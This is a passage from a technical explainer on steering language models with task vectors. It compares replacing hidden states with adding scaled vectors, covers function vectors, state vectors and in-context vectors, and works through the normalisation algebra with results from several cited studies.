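A hidden state is a sum, so a researcher can also replace just some of its parts. Li and colleagues do this with what they call a state vector. They store the attention output at the last separator in each of the first L layers, and on the new prompt they replace those layers' attention outputs with the stored ones.

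Without further changes, this is mathematically equivalent to replacing the hidden state after layer L. Both prompts end in the same arrow, so the first layer starts from the same embedding there. Once its attention output is also the same, its multilayer perceptron receives the same input and gives the same output. The second layer then starts from the same hidden state, and the same reasoning applies to each layer up to L, where the hidden state equals θ. The method doesn't overwrite the embedding, so unlike ordinary replacement, it needs the same separator in both prompts.

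Storing the parts separately lets one improve them before using them. A prompt with ten examples has eleven separators, one in each example and one after the dummy query. Li and colleagues average the state vectors from the last seven, leaving out the earlier ones because the model has seen too few examples at those points. This raised average accuracy over the 12 tasks from 69.4% to 76.0% in Llama 2 7B, and from 41.4% to 47.8% in GPT-J.

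Averaging also made the results much steadier. When Llama 2 7B had to name a landmark's country, a plain task vector gave a mean accuracy of 57.8% over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 26.3 points. The averaged state vector reached 81.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. A single extraction can therefore do very badly by chance, so anyone who uses a single dummy query has good reason to repeat the extraction a few times before judging a task impossible.

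Li and colleagues then treat the change in the state vector from one separator to the next as the contribution of one example. They combine these changes using momentum, a method from gradient descent training that gives weight to earlier steps as well as the latest one, and add the result to the average. This improved accuracy by only 0.3 points in Llama 2 7B and 1.9 in GPT-J. Other standard training methods worked much worse than momentum. With Adam, probably the most common of them, accuracy fell to 6.7% on a test where momentum reached 65.2%. The analogy with gradient descent is therefore loose, and most of the benefit comes from plain averaging.

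Another approach replaces the outputs of only some attention heads. Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, developed it for models that take images as well as text. They run the model 100 times, each time with four new examples, and average each head's output at the last token. The averages therefore draw on 400 examples, more than would fit in one prompt.

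They then search for the heads to replace, using 100 more examples in the format of the prompts the model will eventually answer. Each head starts with some probability of being selected. They draw 32 random sets of heads, replace the outputs of the heads in each set with their averages, and measure how well the model predicts the first token of the correct answer. They then raise the probability of heads that appear in successful sets and repeat. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

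The heads outside the chosen set and all the multilayer perceptrons still respond to the actual query, so replacing heads in late layers does not erase the query's information the way replacing a whole late hidden state would.

Huang and colleagues tested four models on VizWiz, a set of questions that visually impaired people asked about their own photographs. Replacing the heads was more accurate than putting eight examples in the prompt, by 1.3 points in Qwen-VL, 8.7 in Idefics2, 11.0 in VILA-1.5 and 23.5 in MANTIS. The MANTIS figure overstates the method's advantage because that model did worse with examples in the prompt than without any. On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, the gains were 0.5 to 4.1 points.

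However, this comparison uses 500 examples for replacement and only eight for the prompt. With 25 examples in the prompt, Qwen-VL scored 49.8% on VizWiz, compared with 45.6% with replaced heads. Computing the averages from more examples raised the score with replacement to 56.4%.

The averages may matter less than the choice of heads. In VILA-1.5, averages from a single run with four examples gave 57.4% on VizWiz, slightly better than the 55.2% from 100 runs. Ordinary prompting with four examples gave 39.3%. If the search for heads still used its own 100 labelled examples, as it presumably did, much of the gain over prompting comes from the search.

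The method also works on text alone. In Llama 3 8B, replacing heads gave 76.7% on translation between English and Spanish, while putting 400 examples in the prompt gave 68.5%. On antonyms, replacing heads gave 61.7% and prompting gave 57.6%.

The search takes the most computation, so it would help to use one set of heads for several tasks. Heads that Huang and colleagues had chosen on VizWiz gave VILA-1.5 an accuracy of 38.3% on OK-VQA, compared with 36.5% for eight examples in the prompt and 40.6% for heads chosen for that task. *Where and What Matters* reports that the best places for injection differ considerably between tasks and models. Its method finds them for each task by measuring which heads respond most to the presence of examples. Reusing heads is thus a reasonable shortcut between similar tasks, though it gives somewhat lower accuracy than choosing heads for each task.

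### Answers of more than one token

Replacement needs more care when the answer has several tokens. Suppose the software overwrites the newest token's hidden state at layer 14 each time the model generates a token. By that layer, the hidden state encodes the token the model has just written and what came before it, and replacement erases both. The layers above would receive the same vector θ at every position after the query, with no record of the answer so far. The model would probably keep writing the first token of the answer.

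The remedy is to replace the separator's hidden state once and generate the rest normally. Researchers usually do this with a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen layer runs. Models normally generate text with a cache, which stores the results for earlier tokens so that each new step processes only the newest one. A hook that overwrites the last position will then overwrite the hidden state of every generated token, so the hook should run only while the model processes the prompt. Without a cache, the model processes the whole text again at each step, so the hook has to run every time and target the separator by its fixed position.

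After a single replacement, later tokens can still get information about the task in two ways. Their attention heads can attend to the separator, whose hidden states above the injection layer reflect θ. The answer's first token also indicates the task. If the model has begun to answer in French, the most likely continuation is the rest of the French word. Xiong and colleagues observed this in prompts that mixed examples of several tasks. Before generating the first token, the model gave substantial probability to the answers of more than one task, but afterward it tended to settle on a single task.

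Li and colleagues tested longer answers by asking Llama 2 7B which instrument a musician played and letting it write five tokens. Using a state vector raised the share of correct answers from 8.7–25.1% to 67.3–70.3%, depending on how the question was worded. When they asked "What is the meaning of biography?" and used a state vector for translation into French, the model wrote "It is biographie." The French word came after two English ones, so a state vector's effect can last beyond the first token.

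Injecting a state vector may have an advantage over replacing the hidden state at a single layer when the answer is longer than one token. The two methods are equivalent for the first token of the answer, but not for later ones. A state vector changes the separator's hidden states in all of the first L layers, so task information is also available to later tokens in those layers. Replacement after layer L leaves the separator's earlier hidden states as they were in the zero-shot prompt.

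Huang and colleagues improved accuracy on VizWiz and OK-VQA with answers of up to ten tokens, even though their search for attention heads had scored only the first token. But both datasets call for short answers, where a correct start determines most of the rest. If the vector has to guide a whole paragraph, the influence of one replacement may fade, and repeating the replacement at each new token would overwrite that token's hidden state. Adding the vector at each token instead keeps the hidden state as part of the sum.

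## Adding a scaled vector to the hidden state

Scaled addition puts the task vector on top of what the model has already computed. Todd and colleagues did this with function vectors and no coefficient. With the antonym vector v in GPT-J, their procedure has four steps:

1. Start a run on a prompt that ends in the query and its separator, and let the model compute up to layer 9.
2. Add v to the last token's hidden state, h := h + v.
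3. Let the remaining layers run, and read the prediction from the last token.
4. For a longer answer, add v again at layer 9 to each new token the model generates.

Step 4 calls for a hook that changes the newest token's hidden state at every generation step, although such a hook ruins replacement. If the model uses a cache, the hook only has to add v at the newest token, because the stored results for earlier tokens already include the effect of v. Otherwise, it has to add v at every position from the last prompt token onward.

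### Accuracy on zero-shot and shuffled prompts

Todd and colleagues tested addition on zero-shot prompts and on prompts with ten examples whose outputs they had shuffled. The table gives averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, French translation, past tense and plurals.

| Model | Vector added | Zero-shot prompt | Shuffled examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | none | 5.5% | 39.1% |
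| GPT-J | averaged hidden state | 9.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-J | function vector | 57.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | none | 6.7% | 32.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | function vector | 57.1% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | none | 8.2% | 52.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | function vector | 83.8% | 96.5% |

These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten examples, so the 57.5% is the share of GPT-J's in-context performance that the vector restores. Accuracy over all queries would be lower, but the filter does not seem to raise the figures much. When Todd and colleagues removed it, GPT-J's accuracy with the vector fell only slightly on a few tasks.

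The averaged hidden state barely helped on zero-shot prompts, although it doubled accuracy on shuffled ones. A shuffled prompt already shows the model the format and the kind of word to output, so less information has to come from the vector. The choice of layer may also have limited the gain. On antonyms alone, adding the average at layer 12 gave 24.3%, while the main comparison used layer 9 for the function vector. The 9.5% applies to a full-state vector that Todd and colleagues *added*, and it doesn't show how well the same vector would work as a replacement.

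Results vary a lot by task. In a separate experiment with GPT-J, zero-shot accuracy with the function vector ranged from 19.7% on the past tense to 83.2% on capital cities. On 34 further tasks, accuracy averaged 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. For a few tasks, including synonyms, sentiment and naming an athlete's sport, the vector had almost no effect in GPT-J.

Nadaf tested difference vectors on newer models, using the best layer and coefficient for each task. Across six models, scores were 82–98% for the past tense and 85–100% for plurals. The score for naming a word's category was 90% in base Gemma 2 9B but only 9% in base Llama 3.1 8B, and capitalisation worked in Llama and Gemma but almost never in Mistral. Vectors did best on tasks where the model already had some success without them (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87). This fits the view that a vector redirects an ability the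 model already has rather than teaching it a new one.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), the widest survey, tested three steering methods, including function vectors and the replacement method of Hendel and colleagues, on up to 36 models from 14 families. Gains varied widely between models even after a search of every layer for the best place to inject, and several families showed no improvement or got worse. A method's good result on Llama 2 is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a model from another family.

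### Ordinary text

The hidden state at the separator of a zero-shot prompt contains little that the model needs, but in the middle of a sentence it contains much more. After "When I think of sit, I usually", the last token's hidden state represents how far the sentence has got and what could grammatically follow. A vector copied from an arrow in a list of examples contains none of this information, so replacing the hidden state with it would delete the information. Adding the vector keeps it in the sum, along with whatever the attention heads have already gathered about the query. With the antonym vector added, GPT-J completed the sentence with "think of stand", finishing the English phrase before giving the antonym.

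Todd and colleagues put query words into five such sentences and counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens.

| Text before the answer | Antonym, no vector | Antonym | Capitalise | Past tense | Plural | French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% | 94.3% | 49.3% | 82.9% | 51.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% | 84.5% | 67.2% | 72.2% | 41.7% |
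| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% | 76.1% | 16.1% | 36.0% | 19.0% |
| … looked it up in a dictionary and it turns out that it means | 2.7% | 46.0% | 97.8% | 55.8% | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% | 81.5% | 57.2% | 77.0% | 44.2% |

Without a vector, GPT-J usually went on to define the word, because nothing called for an antonym. The low figures therefore don't mean that it can't produce antonyms. With the vector, it wrote fluent but false sentences, such as one in which "limitless" means "finite".

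The last sentence is the hardest test because it requires a synonym, while the vector steers the model toward an antonym. The model gave an antonym in about half the cases. For example, GPT-J gave "correct" as a synonym for "erroneous". Shuffled prompts can't test whether the vector overrides a competing rule, because their examples don't follow one.

"I usually" gave the lowest accuracy for every vector except the antonym one. The sentence needs a verb before the answer, and the vector may act on the verb too. With a Spanish vector and the query "shoes", GPT-J wrote "pense sobre zapatos", translating the whole phrase. The extra words use up some of the five tokens.

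The results on these sentences are not comparable with those on zero-shot prompts, where the past tense scored much lower, at 19.7%. The zero-shot test scores a single token after a single addition, while the sentence test allows five tokens with an addition at each. The benefit of keeping the hidden state follows from how the two operations work, but these experiments don't measure its size, because Todd and colleagues did not try replacement on the same sentences.

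### How an added vector leads to an answer

Function vectors fail in late layers, which suggests that they trigger a later computation and do not contain the answer. They might instead fail because they are too weak there. Hidden states usually get longer with depth, and Todd and colleagues add the same vector whichever layer they inject it into, so its relative strength (α‖θ‖/‖h‖) would fall. A larger coefficient could make up for that, but Nadaf tried coefficients from 0.5 to 5 and still found that early injection worked best, so falling relative strength is probably not the main cause.

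Todd and colleagues also have a neat argument from antonyms. Suppose the vector worked like arithmetic on word embeddings, so that adding v to "big" gave "small". Since the relation runs both ways, adding v to "small" would have to give "big":

big + v = small and small + v = big

Substituting the first equation into the second gives 2v = 0, so v would have to be zero. Requiring only that each sum land closer to the antonym than to the original word also fails, because the first condition requires v to point from "big" towards "small" and the second requires the opposite. Yet a single antonym vector works in both directions, so the model must be doing something more than adding a fixed offset to the word.

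The same reasoning applies to longer cycles. One vector made GPT-J answer "Monday" to "Sunday" and "a" to "z", and another made it answer "Saturday" and "y" to the same inputs. If either were a fixed offset, adding it seven times to a day of the week would have to give the same day, so the offset would again have to be zero.

The tokens that gain probability also depend on the query. With the capital-city vector and the query "South Africa", the log probability of the first token of "Pretoria" rose by 4.7, which multiplies its probability by about 110. The log probability of "London" rose by 1.3, which multiplies its probability by less than four, although "London" is one of the top tokens when the vector is decoded directly. The later layers evidently combined the vector with the query.

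Nadaf's difference vectors decode to incoherent lists of tokens, even on tasks where adding them gives more than 90% accuracy. They may work differently in different model families. On tasks where the answer was not readable with the logit lens before the injection, adding the vector made it readable at intermediate layers in Mistral but changed almost nothing in Llama and Gemma.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether the addition recreates the hidden state that worked examples would have produced. They used two settings where addition worked well, the past tense in a Qwen model and Spanish translation in a Llama model, and started from shuffled prompts. As a reference, they replaced the last token's hidden state at the chosen layer and every later layer with the corresponding state from a correct prompt.

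Adding the function vector achieved 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. The vector had to be 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' hidden states at that layer in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Adding it at the same length as the typical difference did very little. Replacing the hidden state at that layer alone gave less than 2% of the reference effect.

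The last result is weaker evidence against replacement than it seems. Shih and colleagues chose layers 7 and 8 because addition worked there, and at that depth the last token's hidden state may not yet contain the task information from the examples. That would also make the natural difference small and the ratios large. Still, these vectors clearly did not work by recreating the usual hidden state. In Qwen, several other structured vectors of the same length also had an effect, so some of the function vector's effect there may have had little to do with its task.

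A second experiment had a similar result. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a changing state and found a small part of the hidden state that stores it. Editing that part redirected the model's next step in 80% of cases. A function vector did so in 64%, but only 6–13% of its squared length lay in that part. The two interventions had similar effects on the output, although they changed the hidden state in mostly different ways.

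### In-context vectors

A function vector is normally added at one layer and one token. In 2023, Sheng Liu and colleagues proposed a much broader intervention called in-context vectors. It suits changes of style or tone, such as rewriting a rude sentence politely. For each example pair, they run the model separately on the input x_i and the output y_i, then subtract the input's hidden state at the last token from the output's, d_i = h(y_i) − h(x_i). The in-context vector is the first principal direction of these differences, the single direction that best accounts for them.

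*Shifting Perspectives* (2025) gives the formula for this step at one layer, in a closely related method:

w = the unit vector that maximises Σ_i (d_i · w)²

Because of the square, w and −w get the same score, so one has to check which of them points from inputs to outputs. Otherwise, adding the vector may shift the hidden state in the wrong direction.

The next step is to add αw to the hidden state of every token at every layer and rescale the result to its old length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) writes addition with rescaling as

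h := ‖h‖ · (h + αw) / ‖h + αw‖

Rescaling keeps the hidden states from growing as the additions accumulate over the layers, but adding the vector can still shrink the original state's contribution. With h = (3, 4), w = (1, 0) and α = 5, the sum is (8, 4), and rescaling it to h's length of 5 gives about (4.5, 2.2). The second component falls from 4 to about 2.2, although w adds nothing to it.

*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) tested in-context vectors against function vectors, mainly in Llama 2-Chat 7B. Function vectors scored higher on all four tasks that require an exact answer: antonyms, synonyms, capital cities and capitalisation. On capitalisation, the model scored 28.8% with no vector, 97.1% with a function vector and 25.9% with an in-context vector made from plain input–output pairs. The in-context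 vector's score rose to 66.5% when both members of each pair contained the same question and differed only in the answer, with random words in one and the right answer in the other.

The order reversed on two tasks about the style of the text. When the task was to turn negative reviews into positive text, 23.8% of outputs were positive with no vector, 15.4% with a function vector and 86.5% with an in-context vector. When the task was to remove toxicity, using the base version of Llama 2 7B, 67.2% of outputs were safe with no vector, 40.5% with a function vector and 96.2% with an in-context vector.

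These last figures make in-context vectors look better than they are. Brumley and colleagues did not grade outputs that were too repetitive, some of which consisted of "A:" over and over. By their own measure, the text was also clearly less varied than without a vector. Plain input–output pairs gave more fluent text but somewhat weaker steering on these two tasks, though in-context vectors still performed better.

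Brumley and colleagues suggest that attention heads explain the split. Function vectors did well on tasks for which a few heads had a large causal effect and badly on tasks for which none did. The number of layers also mattered. In-context vectors had less effect when added to fewer layers. Function vectors lost accuracy on the exact tasks when added to several layers, but adding them to two middle layers improved results on style and tone by up to 21%. With more than two layers, the generated text began to degrade.

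### Several vectors, subtraction and strength

A second replacement at the same token and layer erases the first. Additions accumulate, so a researcher can inject two vectors with separate coefficients:

h := h + α_1θ_1 + α_2θ_2

The vectors can also go in at different layers. Todd and colleagues did this with the parts of a function vector, adding each head's average output at that head's own layer. This worked about as well as adding the whole sum at one layer, though it did worse on French and better on the past tense. Those parts all came from one task's vector, whereas vectors for two different tasks might well push the model toward different next tokens, and the formula doesn't make the model do both tasks.

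A negative coefficient subtracts the vector, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists as a standard way to control a model with a principal direction. A trait such as politeness has an obvious opposite, but a task usually doesn't. For example, there is no reason to expect that subtracting the capital-city vector would turn capitals into countries. A more plausible use of subtraction is to suppress a task that the prompt would otherwise evoke. Replacement can't be used this way, because overwriting a hidden state with −θ would also reverse the background information that the later layers use.

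Addition also lets the researcher vary the vector's strength, but increasing it doesn't reliably strengthen the task's effect. Brumley and colleagues got incoherent text when they varied the strength of function vectors, while Nadaf, and separately Shih and colleagues, succeeded with coefficients well above 1. The tests differ in how much text they examine. Nadaf's tasks allow at most ten generated tokens, and usually five, so a vector could produce the right word and make later text incoherent without the test detecting it.

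In-context vectors have the same problem. They often needed a high coefficient to have a visible effect, and the coefficient at which the text became incoherent varied from task to task. No single coefficient worked well for all the tasks Brumley and colleagues tried.

### Arithmetic on vectors before injection

Todd and colleagues also combined function vectors to make a vector for a new task. Take the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One vector makes the model copy the first item, another makes it copy the last, and a third makes it name the capital of the first. The combination

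v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

should make it name the capital of the last item, Paris. This is different from adding several tasks' vectors during a run in the hope of getting all of them. The arithmetic produces one vector for one task, and the researcher then injects that vector once.

The same arithmetic on full-state vectors might produce a usable replacement for the hidden state, because adding two of them and subtracting a third would leave one copy of the background they share. Todd and colleagues tested only function vectors, which they added to zero-shot prompts.

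The results for GPT-J cover all queries, including those that the model answers incorrectly when given examples. Each task applies to the last item of a list.

| Task on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Combined vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Company that makes a product | 35% | 30% | 41% |
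| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% |

On the first three tasks, the combined vector did better than ten worked examples of the combined task, even though no such examples were used to make it. GPT-J is not good at finding the last country's capital from examples, so the simpler tasks may yield cleaner vectors than the compound one.

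The gains do not carry over consistently to larger models. For capital cities, the combined vector reached only 37% in Llama 2 13B, compared with 73% for the extracted vector. In the 70B model, it reached 94%, slightly above the extracted vector's 91%. French translation failed in both models, with 12% in the 13B model and 17% in the 70B model, although both translated well when given examples (75% and 84%).

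Todd and colleagues suspect that the arithmetic works when choosing a word and transforming it rely on separate mechanisms. That may be right, but it doesn't explain most of the low scores. On the past tense, the extracted and combined vectors were both poor in GPT-J and Llama 2 13B, and both reached about 94% in the 70B model. The extracted French vector was also weak in all three models. In these low-scoring cases, the problem existed before the vectors were combined, because even the extracted function vector could not get the model to do the compound task.

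## How replacement and addition are related

Both operations are special cases of a single formula:

h := βh + αθ

Replacement sets β to 0 and α to 1, which discards the original hidden state. Scaled addition sets β to 1 and leaves α free. Other settings are possible, such as β = α = 0.5, which gives the average of h and θ.

Replacement is also a kind of addition, because

θ = h + (θ − h)

Overwriting h with θ is the same as adding the vector θ − h with a coefficient of 1. That vector changes from prompt to prompt because h does. Adding one fixed vector can reproduce replacement only if the separator has nearly the same hidden state in every zero-shot prompt. This condition is closest to being met in early layers, before the attention heads have moved much information about the query to the separator.

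### Adding a full-state vector

Suppose that θ is a full-state vector. Taking out a factor of 1 + α gives

h + αθ = (1 + α) · [ h/(1 + α) + αθ/(1 + α) ]

This identity is plain algebra and not a finding from the literature. For positive α, the two weights inside the brackets add up to 1, so the brackets contain a weighted average of h and θ. The factor in front affects only the length, which the next normalisation layer removes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues give the formula for RMSNorm, a common type of normalisation:

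LN(h) = √d · (h/‖h‖) ⊙ γ

Here d is the number of entries in h, γ is a list of learned weights, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Dividing by the length cancels the factor 1 + α, so the next sublayer gets the same input from h + αθ as from the weighted average. The weight on θ is α/(1 + α), which is one half at α = 1, two thirds at α = 2 and nine tenths at α = 9.

How strong the task is in the next sublayer's input also depends on what h and θ have in common. As a toy example, suppose a hidden state has three numbers, one each for the background, the query and the task. The zero-shot state is h = (5, 2, 0) and the full-state vector is θ = (5, 0, 2). The average zero-shot state is (5, 0, 0), so the difference vector is δ = (0, 0, 2). The last column rescales each result so that its background is 5 again, because the next sublayer responds only to the proportions between the numbers.

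| Operation | Hidden state | With the background rescaled to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace with θ | (5, 0, 2) | (5, 0, 2) |
| Add θ, α = 1 | (10, 2, 2) | (5, 1, 1) |
| Add θ, α = 2 | (15, 2, 4) | (5, 0.7, 1.3) |
| Add δ, α = 1 | (5, 2, 2) | (5, 2, 2) |
| Add δ, α = 2 | (5, 2, 4) | (5, 2, 4) |
| Replace with δ | (0, 0, 2) | no background to rescale |

Adding θ with α = 1 gives half the task signal that replacement gives and halves the query signal. The background keeps its full strength because both vectors contain it. Raising α moves the task signal closer to 2, but never past it, and shrinks the query signal further. No coefficient produces (5, 2, 2) from these two vectors.

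This may partly explain why Todd and colleagues got only 9.5% on zero-shot prompts when they added an averaged hidden state without a coefficient. It can't fully explain the result, because the layer mattered too and halving the signal doesn't necessarily halve the accuracy. The closest evidence on how a model responds to such a blend comes from Xiong and colleagues, who injected mixtures of two tasks' vectors. These mixtures shifted probability unevenly from one task's answer to the other's. Adding a full-state vector to a prompt that contains examples of another task should create a similar mixture, with a weight of 1/(1 + α) on the task in the prompt.

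The weights are a fair guide only if h and θ have similar lengths. In general, the direction of the sum depends on the relative strength ρ = α‖θ‖/‖h‖, as one can see by writing

h + αθ = ‖h‖ · (ĥ + ρθ̂)

where ĥ and θ̂ are h and θ scaled to length 1. If θ is half as long as h, it takes α = 2 to give the two directions equal weight.

### Adding a difference vector

A difference vector doesn't force the same trade-off between query and task. Since δ = mean(h_icl) − mean(h_zs), adding it with α = 1 gives, after a change in the order of the terms,

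h + δ = mean(h_icl) + (h − mean(h_zs))

The first term on the right is the averaged full-state vector that replacement would insert. The second term is the current prompt's hidden state minus the average zero-shot state, which should mostly be information about the query. Adding a difference vector is therefore like replacing the hidden state and then adding the query's information back.

If the separator contains little information about the query yet, the second term is small and the two operations give nearly the same result. The term grows at later layers, where replacement loses more of this information. This is again a deduction from the formulas, and it assumes that the model represents the query the same way with and without examples. If the examples change how the separator represents "Corn", the restored information will be slightly wrong for the later layers.

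Addition does not change the query's part of the hidden state, but normalisation can still shrink that part before it reaches the next sublayer. Suppose δ is perpendicular to h and 30% as long. At α = 1, the sum h + αδ is 4% longer than h, so the query's part reaches the sublayer at about 96% of its usual size. At α = 10, the sum is 3.2 times as long as h, and the query's part shrinks to less than a third of its usual size.

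Replacement still makes no sense with a difference vector, as the last row of the table shows.

### What happens as the coefficient grows

Addition with a very large coefficient α does not turn into replacement, even though the weight on a full-state vector approaches 1 as α increases. A proof by Taimeskhanov and colleagues helps explain why.

They write the hidden state after the final layer as

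h + αθ + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything that the layers above the injection add. Each sublayer receives a normalised input, so there is a limit to how large its output can get, however large α is. R(α) is a sum of finitely many such outputs, so it has a limit too. The term αθ has none and eventually outweighs everything else. After the final normalisation, the scores that the model gives to the possible next tokens approach

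LN(θ)Wᵀ

where W is the matrix that converts a hidden state into token scores. With a large negative coefficient, they approach LN(−θ)Wᵀ.

Neither expression contains the prompt, so the model's output becomes whatever the vector decodes to on its own, whatever the query. With a large enough coefficient, the capital-city vector should make GPT-J give the same few capitals for every country. Nadaf's difference vectors decode to incoherent lists of tokens, so adding them with a large coefficient would presumably produce nonsense.

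Measurements on real models fit the proof. At α = 200, the ten most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter" with a difference vector for joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" with one for mathematics. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also measured how well steered models predicted a million tokens of web text. The error levelled off at large coefficients, as expected once the output no longer depends on the text.

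The proof assumes that a vector is added at every token of the prompt, but the argument should still hold when a task vector is added only at the last token. The attention heads at that token read from unmodified tokens, but those tokens are normalised too, so the heads' output is still bounded.

Large-α addition and replacement agree at the first sublayer after the injection. With a full-state vector, that sublayer receives approximately LN(θ) in both cases and adds nearly the same update u. The results then differ:

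- after replacement, the hidden state is θ + u
- after addition with α = 10, it is h + 10θ + u

In the second case, u makes up a much smaller share of the hidden state, and normalisation preserves that imbalance. The next sublayer therefore gets almost the same input as the first. If the first sublayer has retrieved information about "Corn", the sublayers that should turn it into "Yellow" receive almost none of it.

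For example, suppose h = (6, 0), θ = (0, 3), and a later layer adds an update of length 3 perpendicular to the current hidden state.

| Operation | Hidden state | Length | Cosine with θ | Turn caused by the update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (6, 0) | 6.0 | 0.00 | 27° |
| Addition, α = 1 | (6, 3) | 6.7 | 0.45 | 24° |
| Addition, α = 2 | (6, 6) | 8.5 | 0.71 | 19° |
| Addition, α = 10 | (6, 30) | 30.6 | 0.98 | 6° |
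| Replacement | (0, 3) | 3.0 | 1.00 | 45° |

The update is as long as the replaced state, so it turns that state by 45°. At α = 10, the update is a tenth as long as the hidden state and turns it by 6°. The cosine with θ doesn't show this difference, because it is 0.98 at α = 10, almost the same as the 1.00 for replacement. At α = 1 or 2, the dilution is mild, and a few more layers of updates could make up for it.

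Rescaling the sum removes most of the difference. Shrinking (6, 30) to the length of θ gives about (0.6, 2.9), which is close to the (0, 3) that replacement gives. Replacement is therefore the limit of addition followed by rescaling, not of addition alone.

### Replacing only the task component

β doesn't have to be the same for every part of the hidden state. One can set it to 0 for the part that represents the task and to 1 for everything else. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, do this in small transformers that they trained from scratch.

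They compute the average hidden state for each task and subtract the average over all tasks, μ. The results are their task vectors, which act as difference vectors because the subtraction removes the shared background. With three tasks, these vectors lie in a plane, the task subspace. The intervention is

h := μ + t + (I − P)(h − μ)

where t is the task vector, or mixture of task vectors, that they want to inject. P is the projection onto the task subspace, so (I − P)(h − μ) is everything in h − μ that lies outside it.

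This matters most when the hidden state already represents another task. In the three-number example, suppose the prompt's examples have produced h = (5, 2, −2), where −2 stands for a competing task. Adding δ = (0, 0, 2) gives (5, 2, 0), so the two tasks cancel. Replacing only the third number gives (5, 2, 2), which represents the new task at full strength and keeps the query. Replacing all of h with θ = (5, 0, 2) would lose the query.

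Yan and colleagues tested the intervention on three kinds of sequence: rolls of a biased die, Markov chains (in which each state depends only on the previous one) and input–output pairs from a linear function. The task was the die's bias, the chain's transition probabilities or the function's weights. They injected random mixtures of three task vectors and compared the model's predictions with the correct predictions for each mixture. For dice and Markov chains, they measured the difference with KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical.

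| Sequences | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dice | KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Markov chains | KL divergence | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Linear regression | root mean squared error | 2.8 | 1.1 |

The control experiments on Markov chains convincingly show that the intervention needs the right vector for each task, and that finding the plane that contains these vectors is not enough. Random vectors of the same length as the task vectors barely reduced the divergence, from 0.231 to 0.223. Vectors in the right plane left it at 0.143 when two of the tasks were swapped and at 0.198 when all three were mixed up. Injecting only the vector for the largest task in each mixture gave 0.092, worse than the 0.062 for the mixture itself, so the models do respond to intermediate blends.

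A second experiment suggests that this method might miss information about unfamiliar tasks. Yan and colleagues trained models on three common tasks and many rare ones, then subtracted the task component from the hidden states. On the common tasks, this removed 84% of the benefit of context in linear regression, and it made predictions for dice and Markov chains worse than with no context. On tasks absent from training, it removed at most 13% of the benefit. The information about these unfamiliar tasks was mostly in another small subspace, nearly perpendicular to the first. Subtracting the component in that subspace removed 85% to almost 100% of the benefit on unfamiliar tasks and at most 4% on common ones. If a prompt contains examples of an unfamiliar task, replacing only the task component would probably leave much of the information about that task in place, whereas replacing the whole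 hidden state would delete it at that token.

The method also requires a hidden state in which the task is a separate term. In the first three of the Markov chain model's six layers, the average hidden state for each task and current token was close to the sum of one vector for the task and another for the token. In the last two layers, 42% and 51% of the variation among these averages came from an interaction between task and token, so the hidden state had no cleanly separable task component to replace.

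For pretrained language models, the evidence so far is only observational. Yan and colleagues studied 12 models with up to 8 billion parameters on word tasks such as antonyms and French translation. As the prompt included more examples, the hidden state moved towards the vector for the right task, most clearly in the middle layers. But they didn't test whether replacing the task component changes what the models do. That test would require vectors for several tasks, since the task subspace and the overall average both depend on having more than one.

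### Keeping the length constant

The extra length dilutes later updates, so another option is to change the hidden state's direction while keeping its length. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes two existing methods that do this and proposes a third.

Spherical interpolation turns h towards θ along the shortest arc until the two have a chosen cosine similarity c. Let d be θ scaled to length 1, and let p be the part of h perpendicular to d, also scaled to length 1. The new hidden state is

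h := ‖h‖ · [ c·d + √(1 − c²)·p ]

With h = (6, 0), θ = (0, 3) and c = 0.8, this gives (3.6, 4.8), which has length 6, the same as h. In the common formula, this is 0.6h + 1.6θ, so β and α have both changed. At c = 1, the result is (0, 6), which replaces h with θ scaled to the length of h.

Addition followed by rescaling moves h along the same arc as spherical interpolation, but the researcher sets α rather than the direction itself, so the resulting direction depends on the length of h. With α = 2.67, the cosine is 0.8 when h = (6, 0) but 0.55 when h = (12, 0). Spherical interpolation gives 0.8 in both cases.

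The right c depends on the type of vector. A full-state vector already has a high cosine similarity with a hidden state from the same position and layer, so c must exceed that similarity to have any effect, and c = 1 is a sensible choice. With a function vector or difference vector, c = 1 would erase the background, as ordinary replacement would.

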